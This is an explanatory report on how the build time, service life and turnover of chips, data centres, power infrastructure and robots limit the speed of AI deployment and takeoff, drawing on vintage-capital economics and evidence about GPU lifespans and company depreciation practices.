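# How physical capital turnover limits the speed of AI deployment and takeoff

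## What it means for physical capital to limit AI

Physical capital is the machinery, buildings and equipment that an economy uses to produce goods and services. AI models run on specialised chips in data centres that draw large amounts of electricity, and they need a machine or a person to change anything outside a computer. Chips, data centres, power stations and industrial machines all take time to build, and most stay in use for years. Capital turnover is the gradual change in the make-up of this capital as owners add new equipment and retire old equipment.

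How much physical capital limits AI depends partly on how long takeoff lasts, which researchers dispute. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) computes illustrative scenarios in which this period lasts from less than half a year to more than fifty years, depending on how strongly AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Equipment that takes a few years to build would hardly matter over fifty years, but over half a year it could be the main thing holding AI back, or it could be irrelevant because everything important happens on machines already in place.

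### The physical chain behind AI

The chain begins with chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, describes them as the most important physical input to training and running AI systems. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides production into design, fabrication (making the circuits on silicon wafers) and packaging (joining the pieces into a working unit). According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates the logic wafers that do the calculating, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data, and TSMC packages the two together.

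AI firms already use most of the supply of some of these parts, so they can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, by value, in 2025. Making many more AI chips therefore requires new factory capacity.

Manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. A data centre is a group of buildings full of these racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the supply of power determines where developers build data centres. Epoch AI includes in a data centre's power load the chips, the other processors and storage in each server, the switches that connect servers, and the cooling and lighting of the whole site. Power stations, transmission lines and substations supply this power. The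 chain ends with the machines through which AI acts on the world, such as robots, vehicles, laboratory instruments and factory equipment.

### Capital stocks, explained with a fleet of cars

Cars illustrate economists' standard terms for how equipment accumulates and ages. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million light vehicles in operation in the United States, with an average age of 12.8 years. Those vehicles are a capital stock, meaning all the units installed and usable at a given moment. The cars built in 2015 form one vintage, the part of the stock that dates from a single period and carries that period's technology. A more efficient engine is an embodied technology because a driver can get it only by buying a newer car. A better navigation app also works in old cars, so it is not embodied.

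Service life is the time from an asset's installation to its retirement. The OECD's manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) notes that identical assets bought at the same time rarely retire together, so statisticians use a spread of retirement dates around an average. Owners can also retire assets that still work, such as a car that is no longer worth the expense of keeping. The OECD's *Service Lives and Retirement of Assets* therefore treats service life as an economic concept, which can change while the asset stays physically the same.

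"Depreciation" has two meanings that people often confuse. In the first, the depreciation rate δ is the share of a stock lost each year to wear or retirement. American vehicles have a scrappage rate of 4.5%, which would imply an average service life of about 22 years if it applied equally to cars of every age. (The average age of cars on the road is much lower, because most of them still have years of use left.) The OECD manual, like most accounting, uses the second meaning, which is loss of value with age. The two can differ widely. In the manual's example, a six-month-old car may have lost none of its productive efficiency and still sell for 20% less than a new one.

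Obsolescence is the loss of an asset's value when something better arrives, even though the asset still works. When electronic calculators appeared in the 1960s, existing electromechanical ones suddenly lost value, though they could add as well as before. Owners may retire an obsolete machine early or keep using it for less demanding work.

Turnover time is how long it takes until half of a stock consists of equipment newer than a given date. Americans registered just over 16 million new vehicles in 2024, and at that pace newer vehicles would make up half the fleet after about nine years. Economists refine this rough estimate with vintage-capital models. Lead time runs from the decision to buy or build an asset until it is in use, including any wait in a queue, while build time leaves the queue out. If a buyer collects a popular car six months after ordering it, and the car took three weeks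 to make and deliver, the lead time is six months and the build time is three weeks.

### Replacing, expanding and waiting

Arguments that physical capital will slow AI often conflate three limits: how fast owners replace old equipment, how fast they can add to what they have, and how long they must wait for each new piece. A capital stock can be slow in one of these respects and fast in another.

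At a scrapping rate of 4.5%, the car fleet lost about 13 million vehicles a year, so most of the 16 million new ones were replacements and only about three million enlarged the fleet. Vehicles less than a year old made up between 5% and 6% of the total. A new engine design can therefore spread through the fleet only slightly faster than old cars leave it.

AI chips also stay in use for years, but their stock gets newer mainly through growth, while the stock of cars gets newer mainly through replacement. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers that the chips remain in OpenAI's fleet for several years while the fleet grows. World AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data page updated in November 2026. If the stock started that year at 100 units and nobody retired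 a chip, it would end the year at 260, and 62% of it would be less than a year old. If the stock had stayed the same size and each chip ran for five years, only about 20% of it would be less than a year old.

A long service life is therefore weak evidence that new technology will spread slowly, unless the stock has also stopped growing. The stock of AI computing power grows through better chips as well as more of them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's TPU chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Factory output still limits how fast the stock can expand. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

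Delays affect when equipment comes into use more than how fast the stock grows. Epoch AI estimated that, by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for counting installed compute, but only about 16 million were in operation. The difference follows from an assumed lag of one quarter between sale and use, and a longer lag would widen it. Such a delay need not slow growth if firms order enough equipment in advance, because a large amount can then arrive every month even though each item took years to prepare. Lead times matter most when demand rises unexpectedly, since the equipment arriving this year was ordered in earlier years.

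### Capability, copies and the physical economy

A shortage of equipment might limit what the best AI system can do, how many copies of it can run at once, or how much of the physical economy those copies can change. The constraints on each differ enough that a shortage may tightly limit one while barely affecting another.

A developer needs computing power to run experiments and train more capable systems, but it does not need the whole world's supply. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under a quarter of the number in operation worldwide. A leading developer can therefore get more by outbidding other users, without waiting for a new factory. Better algorithms can also raise capability on the same chips.

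Running a capable system is a separate requirement, and Burtsev gives it a simple form. A capability is deployable only if the computing power needed to run it is no greater than the power that existing infrastructure supports. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that capacity grows by 0.25 a year in continuous terms, or about 28% annually. The outcome then depends on how much spare capacity exists when software first reaches human level:

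| Capacity at that moment, relative to need | Effect in Burtsev's model |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Infrastructure stays ahead of software throughout |
| 2 times | Infrastructure becomes the limit later and lengthens the takeoff |
| 0.75 times | Infrastructure already delays human-level AI, and then superintelligence |

In Burtsev's middle case, software alone would take about 12 years to go from human level to superintelligence, while computing capacity would need almost 16 years to reach the required size. These figures rest on assumed inputs, and the assumed growth rate for capacity is far below the 2.6-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured. At the measured rate, capacity would reach the required size in about four years and would no longer be the constraint. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, however, software goes from human level to superintelligence in less than half a year, and even at the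 measured rate capacity would grow by only about half in that time. Burtsev acknowledges that more computing power can also speed up the research itself, but the model leaves this out. A shortage of chips may therefore hold back capability as well as deployment.

The number of copies depends on how many chips are installed and how much of their capacity each copy uses. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that the hardware for one digital worker would cost roughly $15,000, based on an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and hardware prices at the time. The figure is crude, and serving many AI agents at once takes memory and fast links between chips as well as computing power. Using a measure that includes all three, Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold,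 so the number of copies can grow faster than a count of chips would suggest.

Changing the physical economy takes other kinds of equipment, such as robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an advanced industrial robot costs around $100,000, several times their figure for the computing behind a digital worker, although they expect the price to fall as production grows. Some delays have causes other than capital. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often takes three to five more years to reach widespread use, because of regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Coding assistants, which require no new machinery from users, became common among software developers within one to four years.

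### Two views of the pace

Some researchers expect AI progress to outrun physical constraints. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", setting off an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists several such feedback loops, many of which need no new hardware. AI could make the training of its successor more efficient, fine-tune its own weights, or improve the software that surrounds the model. If such gains are large enough, the result is a software-only takeoff on roughly the chips already installed. AI might also shorten the physical delays. Ord describes a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the research behind faster chips, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and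 so on would all fit within four years. For the wider economy, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that once AI can replace workers, output can pay for more AI workers, which raises output again. They argue that standard growth models then allow growth of more than 30% a year. They leave open whether physical bottlenecks would prevent this, but object that people who invoke bottlenecks seldom say how much growth these would still permit.

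Others expect physical constraints to set the pace. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, traces this reasoning in the arguments of two speakers. They argue that self-improving AI needs massive, specialised computing infrastructure, which takes years to build, so AI cannot spread rapidly around the world, and society has time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. On this view, software can only partly overcome the constraint, because researchers have to test promising ideas in large experiments, which take chips and time. A mathematical result from Ord supports part of this case. If each round of a feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the gain from each round, though growth could still be faster than exponential. The time per round, which Ord calls the generation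 time, probably cannot shrink towards zero, and its minimum may be long for a loop that includes making new chips. People who hold this view also expect delays outside computing. An AI that knows how to run a better factory still needs someone to build the factory, and some researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues contend that organisations and regulators take years to adapt, whatever the technology can do.

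## How new equipment displaces old: vintage-capital models

When a better machine comes on the market, the machines already in use stay as they are. Economists use vintage-capital models to work out how long those older machines will make up most of the stock. The models treat the capital stock as a set of vintages, with a new one added each year while old ones wear out or are scrapped.

### Solow's machines and Johansen's plants

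Robert Solow wrote one of the first vintage-capital models in 1958 to fix a weakness in his own theory of growth. In the earlier theory, technical progress made all equipment more productive at the same rate, whatever its age. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote Solow's later complaint: "It is as if all technical progress were something like time-and-motion study." Better organisation can raise the output of old machines, but many inventions can't. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, gives the example of jet engines, which could not affect productivity until airlines bought jet aircraft.

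In Solow's vintage model, a machine keeps the technology it had at installation. To add up machines of different ages, the model counts them in efficiency units, so a machine that does twice the work counts as two. Let i be spending on equipment in a given year, q the number of efficiency units that each unit of spending bought in that year, and δ the yearly loss to wear. The stock at time t is then

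k(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−δs) · q(t−s) · i(t−s) ds

Each year's purchases therefore count toward the capital stock at that year's quality, minus the wear since then. Suppose a firm spends 100 a year on equipment for three years. New equipment is 4% better each year, and installed equipment loses 10% of its capacity a year. Just after the third purchase, the oldest equipment counts for 81 units, the second year's for 94 and the newest for 108.

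In Solow's model, workers can move freely between machines of different vintages. As better machines arrive, firms shift labour towards them, and the output of the old ones falls but never reaches zero. Firms in this model have no reason to scrap a machine that still works.

The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen restricted that flexibility in *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth* (1959). He proposed that a firm can choose among many combinations of labour and equipment before it builds, but that installed equipment needs a constant amount of labour for the rest of its life. Edmund Phelps later named this technology "putty-clay", because equipment can be shaped like putty before it is installed but is fixed like hardened clay afterwards. A company planning a warehouse might choose between 200 human pickers and 20 technicians with a fleet of robots.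 If it builds for pickers, the warehouse will keep needing them, however cheap robots become.

The assumption fits some kinds of equipment better than others. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, considers it reasonable for an industrial plant but too rigid for computers, since firms gradually moved staff from old mainframes to networks of personal computers. By the same reasoning, chip factories and power stations are probably closer to clay than chips are.

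Johansen also had to specify how equipment leaves the stock, and he analysed three cases: equipment lasts for ever, a constant share of it disappears each year, or every unit works perfectly for a fixed number of years and then fails (Førsund and Vislie, 2011, *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies*). In the constant-share case, faster scrapping shrinks the stock but also speeds up the replacement of old equipment by better equipment. When technology is improving, an economy that scraps more can therefore produce more.

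### The dispute over embodiment

During the 1960s, economists argued about whether growth depended on new technology being built into new equipment. Hercowitz's *The "Embodiment" Controversy* describes a dispute between Solow and Dale Jorgenson over how much technological change requires investment before it can affect output. Jorgenson argued in 1966 that progress requiring new equipment did not differ in principle from progress that didn't. If statisticians measured equipment in units of constant quality, he reasoned, better machines would appear in the accounts as more capital.

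Edward Denison claimed in 1964 that the age of the capital stock mattered little for policy, because making it a year younger would hardly raise output. Greenwood and Jovanovic later estimated that equipment improves by about 4% a year and put its share of income at 17%. On those figures, equipment that was a year newer on average would add only about 0.7% to output, which shows why Denison's claim seemed plausible. But his argument depends on equipment improving slowly. If each year's equipment were twice as good as the last, a year's difference in age would matter a great deal.

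Phelps raised a different objection in 1962. *The importance of the embodied question revisited* (Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro, 1999) recounts his finding that long-run growth depends only on the total rate of technical progress, regardless of how much of it is embodied in new equipment. A larger embodied share only brings the economy to its long-run path sooner. The 1999 paper reaches a different result by letting progress come from experience in production. In its model, embodied progress makes existing equipment obsolete, which raises the cost of using capital and permanently changes the growth rate.

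The effect of embodiment was also hard to detect in the data. Solow explains that embodiment works through changes in the average age of equipment, which barely changes in an economy that grows steadily. In *Leif Johansen (1930-1982)*, he also calls Johansen's putty-clay model "empirically elusive", but still thinks it is the best representation for studying investment. *Vintage capital theory* (Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, 2011) attributes the collapse of research on vintage models in the late 1960s to this controversy and to the models' growing technical difficulty.

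Economists returned to vintage-capital models in the 1990s, when they had better mathematical methods and, above all, better data. Robert Gordon had compiled equipment prices adjusted for improvements in quality. The rate at which these prices fall relative to the prices of consumer goods measures the technical progress embodied in new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate this rate at about 4% a year for the postwar United States and attribute 63% of output growth to this embodied progress.

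Other estimates are much lower. Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital*, attributed at most about 20% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) in American manufacturing between 1949 and 1983 to embodiment. Hulten's figure and Greenwood and Jovanovic's are shares of different totals, and they also rest on different measures of output. Hulten counts better equipment as extra output, while Greenwood and Jovanovic measure output in consumer goods. Hulten estimated that the best equipment in use was up to 23% more efficient than the average. Whelan (2003), in *Embodiment, Productivity and the Age Distribution of Capital*, even found that older capital went with higher measured productivity in industry-level data, possibly because firms use new equipment badly until they learn how to run it.

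Embodiment's contribution to national growth is therefore unsettled. The spread of a single technology is easier to analyze, because an engineer can usually tell whether it needs new equipment. If it does, the remaining unknown is how quickly the existing stock of equipment is replaced.

### How fast the new share rises

Suppose a stock of size K₀ grows at a steady rate g, a constant share δ of it disappears each year, and from today owners buy only the new design. After T years the whole stock has grown to K₀e^(gT), while K₀e^(−δT) of today's equipment is left. Dividing the second by the first gives the old share, e^(−(g+δ)T). The rest is new:

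new share after T years = 1 − e^(−(g+δ)T)

The turnover time is the T at which this share reaches one half, which is ln 2/(g+δ), or about 0.69/(g+δ). An extra percentage point of growth therefore shortens the turnover time as much as an extra percentage point of retirement. Greenwood and Jovanovic, citing the historian Paul David, note that in the early 1900s fast-expanding American industries such as tobacco and fabricated metal tended to adopt electric power first because they were installing more equipment anyway.

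If, for illustration, an electricity grid grows by 2% a year (g = 0.02) and loses 3% of its equipment a year (δ = 0.03), half the grid is new after about 14 years and 90% after 46 years.

If a stock of computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, again an assumed figure, and δ = 0.2, then the continuous growth rate in the formula is g = ln 3.3, or about 1.19. Half of this capacity is new after about six months, and 90% after 20 months. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, half would be new after about seven months.

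The value of δ matters much more for the grid than for computing. Whelan lists the depreciation rates that American statisticians used in 1997, including 0.05 for electrical transmission equipment and 0.30 for mainframe computers. Raising δ from 0.03 to 0.05 shortens the grid's turnover time from 14 years to ten. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.30 leaves the turnover time for computing close to six months, and even if nobody ever retired a chip, it would rise only to seven months.

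The computing example measures computing power, so its growth combines more chips with better ones. A new chip that does five times the work of an old one counts five times as much towards the new share. Measuring watts of power drawn ignores that advantage and gives a slower result. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the growth (in logarithms) came from better chips, so that power drawn and computing done per watt each rose about 1.8-fold a year. New chips would then draw half of the watts after about ten months. Watts are the better measure of how quickly data centres themselves change, while computing power is the better measure of what work the new chips can do.

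The formula is least accurate in cases like the American car fleet. With growth of about 1% a year and a scrappage rate of 4.5%, it gives a turnover time of almost 13 years, compared with a rough estimate of nine from dividing half the fleet by yearly registrations. The formula assumes that new cars are scrapped at the same rate as old ones, while the rough estimate assumes that no new cars are scrapped. If every car lasted exactly 22 years, as in Johansen's third case, turnover would take between ten and eleven years. Since owners mostly scrap old cars, the formula probably overstates the turnover time here. Assuming a fixed lifetime makes almost no difference for the growing grid, where turnover would still take about 14 years if every piece of equipment lasted exactly 33.

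### Adding a lead time and a limit on output

The formula assumes that owners can install the new design at once. If the first new units take L years to arrive, the new share stays at zero until then, while owners continue to receive equipment of the old design that they had already ordered. After year L, the share follows the same curve with T − L in place of T, so turnover time becomes L + ln 2/(g+δ). Lead times therefore lengthen turnover proportionally far more for a stock that turns over quickly than for one that turns over slowly. An assumed lead time of two years would lengthen the grid's turnover time from 14 years to 16, and computing's from six months to two and a half years.

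A ceiling on the yearly output of equipment keeps the stock from growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, because deliveries would have to grow at the same rate. A stock that grows 3.3-fold a year needs 3.3 times as much new equipment each year as the year before. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that an economy's capacity to produce equipment is finite, so not every firm can adopt a new technology at the same time.

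Suppose manufacturers can deliver at most M units a year. New equipment then builds up to (M/δ)(1 − e^(−δT)), old equipment shrinks as before, and the two are equal after (1/δ) ln(1 + δK₀/M) years. If M is half the initial stock of computing capacity and δ is still 0.2, turnover takes about 20 months instead of six. Growth also slows as the stock approaches a maximum of M/δ, in this case 2.5 times its initial size.

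The table gives the new share of the computing stock in each case, counted in computing power.

| Time since the new design appeared | No constraint | Two-year lead time | Output capped at half the initial stock a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| 1 year | 75% | 0% | 36% |
| 2 years | 94% | 0% | 55% |
| 3 years | 98% | 75% | 67% |

With the lead time, nothing changes for two years, but by the third year the equipment stock is newer than it would be under the cap. A company or government that looked only at the first two years would misjudge which constraint was worse. The cap also limits computing power less strictly than it limits the number of chips, because a factory that can't make more chips may still make better ones.

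### Why owners scrap machines that still work

The formula treats δ as a fixed number, but owners decide when to retire equipment. Whelan's model explains this decision by adding a yearly support cost to Solow's model. Support includes technical staff, maintenance, software and training, and its yearly cost is a fixed share s of the computer's purchase price. If s is 0.15, a computer that cost $1,000 takes $150 a year to support. The computer's earnings fall over time because firms move work to newer and cheaper machines. Once its earnings no longer cover the support cost, the owner scraps it even though it still works.

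Let m be a new computer's yearly earnings per dollar of purchase price, and let these earnings fall at a rate p, the rate at which computers of constant quality get cheaper. The owner retires the machine at the age T where

m · e^(−pT) = s

Competition sets m so that the machine's discounted lifetime earnings, after support costs, just repay its price. Whelan illustrates the model with an interest rate of 3%, physical wear of 9% a year, p = 0.2 and s = 0.07. Solving the equations with these values gives a service life of about nine and a half years. Doubling the support cost cuts this to just over seven years. Doubling p instead cuts it to just under six, so faster progress raises δ as well as g.

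Whelan's evidence comes from studies in which Stephen Oliner measured how mainframes, terminals, storage devices and printers lost value with age, after allowing for the higher quality of newer models. The remaining loss was too large to be physical wear, which is what it would be if Solow's model were right. The rates were higher than those for almost all other kinds of equipment, even though Oliner had studied mainly IBM machines, which IBM repaired under contract at its own expense. The rate of loss also rose as most of these machines aged, and it was higher in later years, even though computers were if anything becoming more reliable.

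Expected scrapping explains all of this. A computer loses value faster as its retirement approaches, and faster technical progress brings retirement forward. For mainframes and terminals, Whelan's model fits Oliner's figures best with no physical wear and with yearly support costs of 17% and 15% of the purchase price, respectively. Its typical error for mainframes is 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the best constant rate of loss. However, Whelan chose these values to match the same figures, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. A constant rate fits equally well for printers, which Whelan attributes to the slower fall in their quality-adjusted prices.

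A computer's value therefore falls much faster than its capacity to do work. Whelan recalculated the American computer stock for 1997 by what the machines could still produce, and found a stock of mainframes 72% larger than in the official accounts. The official depreciation rate for personal computers was implausibly low, so Whelan first rebuilt their official stock using the mainframe schedule. The recalculated stock was 44% larger than the rebuilt one. The official rate of 0.30 for mainframes is therefore a poor guide to δ in the turnover formula, because it mostly measures value lost before retirement. Rapid write-downs in a company's accounts are equally weak evidence that its machines are about to leave service.

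The retirement rule also implies that a shortage of new equipment slows turnover in two ways. Fewer new machines arrive, and old ones stay in service longer because prices stay high enough for them to earn more than their support costs.

### Why adoption starts slowly and old equipment still attracts money

In all the models above, firms invest only in the newest vintage. *Investment in vintage capital* (Jovanovic and Yatsenko, 2010) points out that real firms also refurbish old buildings and repair old machines. A single firm usually takes years to adopt an innovation fully, and its share of new equipment tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The turnover formula cannot produce this shape because its curve is steepest at the start.

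Jovanovic and Yatsenko get an S-shaped curve by combining two assumptions. The first is that equipment of different vintages is complementary, so the productivity of one vintage depends on how much a firm has of the others. An extra unit of any vintage adds most when the firm has little of that vintage. The second is that users learn gradually, obtaining only a fraction 1 − e^(−φs) of what a new technology can do after s years. Following evidence that factories finish most of their learning about new capital in five or six years, they set φ at 0.6, so users complete 95% of their learning in five years.

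Neither assumption is enough alone. Without learning, a firm holds the most of a new vintage, relative to its output, on the first day and less each year after that. Without complementarity, it has no reason to spread its purchases out. It waits until a vintage offers the best compromise between being new and being familiar, and then buys everything at once. If vintages improve at a rate γ, the wait is

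D = (1/φ) ln(1 + φ/γ)

Jovanovic and Yatsenko choose γ = 0.0075 for capital in general, which gives a D of 7.3 years. When both assumptions hold, investment in a vintage starts small, grows as users learn, and then declines.

Firms keep investing in old equipment for longer when newer equipment is a poorer substitute for it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 20, investment in a vintage stops when the technology is nine years old, while at an elasticity of 10 it never stops but becomes very small after about 15 years.

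In the model, investment peaks between five and ten years after a technology appears. Jovanovic and Yatsenko find that this fits the delays observed inside firms, such as when American railroads switched to diesel locomotives, but only if vintages substitute easily for each other. With lower elasticities of substitution, the predicted delays are far too long. The model is not meant to explain the much longer delays between the first firms to adopt and the last. The figure of 7.3 years also does not apply to computing. If γ were 0.3 and learning took just as long, D would be less than two years, because a firm that waits for a faster-improving technology to become familiar gives up more.

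### When the models mislead

The turnover formula assumes constant rates of growth and retirement. A sudden rise in orders makes a stock turn over faster than its past growth suggests, and a shortage of factories or materials makes it turn over more slowly. Solow's and Johansen's models also assume full employment. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) said that he had paid too little attention to demand, and that slumps change both how much new equipment firms install and how soon they scrap the old. A recession could therefore slow turnover in the rest of the economy even while AI improved quickly.

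New equipment can also do a larger share of the important work than its share of the stock, because firms often give their newest machines the most demanding jobs and keep old ones as backups. One developer can train a more capable system before half the world's computing capacity is new. Turnover time is more informative about changes that need most of a stock to be new, such as running AI across a whole economy.

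The most serious error is applying these models to improvements that need no new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe the Lawrence no. 2 cotton mill in the United States, whose detailed inventories record no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Yet output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, or almost 60% over the period, as people learned to run the same machines better. Other improvements need only a cheap modification. Solow had heard that much chemical engineering technology is designed to be added to existing equipment, and noted that embodiment can become unimportant then.

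Software is the extreme case because its owner can copy it to every compatible machine within days. If a better algorithm doubles the useful work each installed chip can do, the effective stock of chips doubles as soon as owners install it. Hardware growing 3.3-fold a year would take about seven months to double, and a grid growing 2% a year would take 35 years.

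## How long AI chips and servers stay in use

Estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one to nine years, mostly because people measure the time until different events. The end point may be when the chip breaks, becomes too slow to train the leading models, rents for less than it costs to run, or is fully written off in its owner's accounts. An Nvidia A100 bought in 2020 might have stopped training leading models after about four years and been fully written off after five or six, but still be earning money in 2026. The rate δ in the turnover formula depends on when owners retire their chips, which may not coincide with any of these events.

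Most of the evidence concerns four generations of Nvidia chips. From oldest to newest, they are the V100, A100, H100 and B200.

### How often chips break

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives replacement records from Delta, a computing cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre replaced four of 448 Nvidia A100 GPUs (graphics processing units) in 895 days and two of 608 Nvidia H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. The H100 rate is imprecise because it is based on only two replacements, and it could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even at a constant 3% a year, more than 80% of the chips would last six years.

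A much higher figure of 9% a year comes from misreading stoppages in Meta's data as dead chips. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, and faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 of them. Those 220 are equivalent to about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips. But a stoppage seldom means a dead chip, since a restart clears most memory errors.

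Used chips also hold up well. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year. They logged 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight were hardware failures, and only one of those was in a GPU. The team had stress-tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones, so an unscreened batch would probably do worse.

Cooling also affects how long GPUs last. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* describes survival data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% in the coolest positions but had fallen to just over 60% in the warmest.

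The widely repeated claim that AI chips last only one to three years comes from a weak source. Goedecke traces it to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed Google architect as saying "I think the lifespan will be three years at most" under heavy use. The quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which would encourage them to give confident answers. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post on a Princeton University blog, relies on the same architect for the physical part of its one-to-three-year estimate, and adds a separate argument that better chips make old ones obsolete. Google's head of infrastructure has since said that TPUs seven and eight years old are running at full utilisation.

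### How long chips train leading models

Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stays useful for the most demanding job, training frontier models. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. For each design, Epoch measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because that design might be used for another. Among chips at least as new as the V100, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

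Five designs from the V100 onwards remained, with a median frontier life of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, so frontier lives have lengthened, although five designs is a small sample. Leaving out designs still in use may also make the result too low, because the longest-lived designs are the most likely to be missing.

A chip's years of frontier training are counted from the release of its design, so late buyers get fewer of them. If the design is typical, a company that buys a chip two years after release can expect only about two years of frontier training from it. The chip is then available for smaller training runs or for inference (running finished models for users).

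### What company accounts assume

Companies spread the price of a server over the years they expect to use it. A longer accounting life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit, but doesn't change when the company paid. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the figures in the latest annual reports.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Latest change listed |
|---|---|---|
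| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut from six to five for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most extended to 5.5, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Extended from five, January 2023 |

Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* records that Amazon lengthened the useful life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Amazon partly reversed this in 2025, citing the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI, and the cut added $1.4 billion to that year's expenses. Meta made its change in the same month and expected to save about $2.9 billion. Sean's comparison, from October 2026, lists no later changes at any of the five companies. Hudson Labs found that Fastly,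 a much smaller cloud company, went from five years to six in early 2026.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, argues that Amazon and Meta could both be honest even though they changed their estimates of equipment life in opposite directions. Under accounting rules, the estimate depends on how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, and companies have different replacement plans. A company that overstates this period also has to correct it later. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

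These lifetimes are forecasts by companies that can see their own servers' failure and usage records, so the forecasts are better evidence than an outsider's guess. But they cover all kinds of servers, and none of the companies reports AI chips separately.

### The dispute over profitable life

The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His estimate assumes that chips last two to three years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates also puts their economic life at about three years. By his figures, reported in Tully's *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (2026), an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth.

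Operators say they move older chips to less demanding work. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises the research firm Alpine Macro's argument that inference seldom needs the newest hardware and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. If so, the charge Amazon took for retiring equipment early must have been for other equipment.

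Part of the disagreement is about what "economic life" means. A chip passes Brightman's test if its revenue covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of capital. A chip that fails may have been a bad purchase, but under the retirement rule from Whelan's model, its owner still gains by running it as long as its revenue covers its running costs.

By that rule, the A100 has a long life. Zeoli reports that Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020 and that the going rate in September 2026 was between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour. If rents keep falling at that rate from the middle of the range and running costs stay the same, rents will only just cover running costs in about six years, when the design will be twelve years old. CoreWeave has already signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

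The H100's rent has fallen faster, although it has risen recently. It was above $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025 but had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. Zeoli puts the price of an H100 bought in late 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and calculates that renting it out 70% of the time would clear $32,500 in the first year but only about $12,000 a year from the fourth. Even at the $1.70 low, it would have cleared about $8,000 a year, more than the $6,667 a year needed to write off its price over six years. These rents don't support Brightman's fourth-year loss, although Zeoli's figures leave out the cost of capital.

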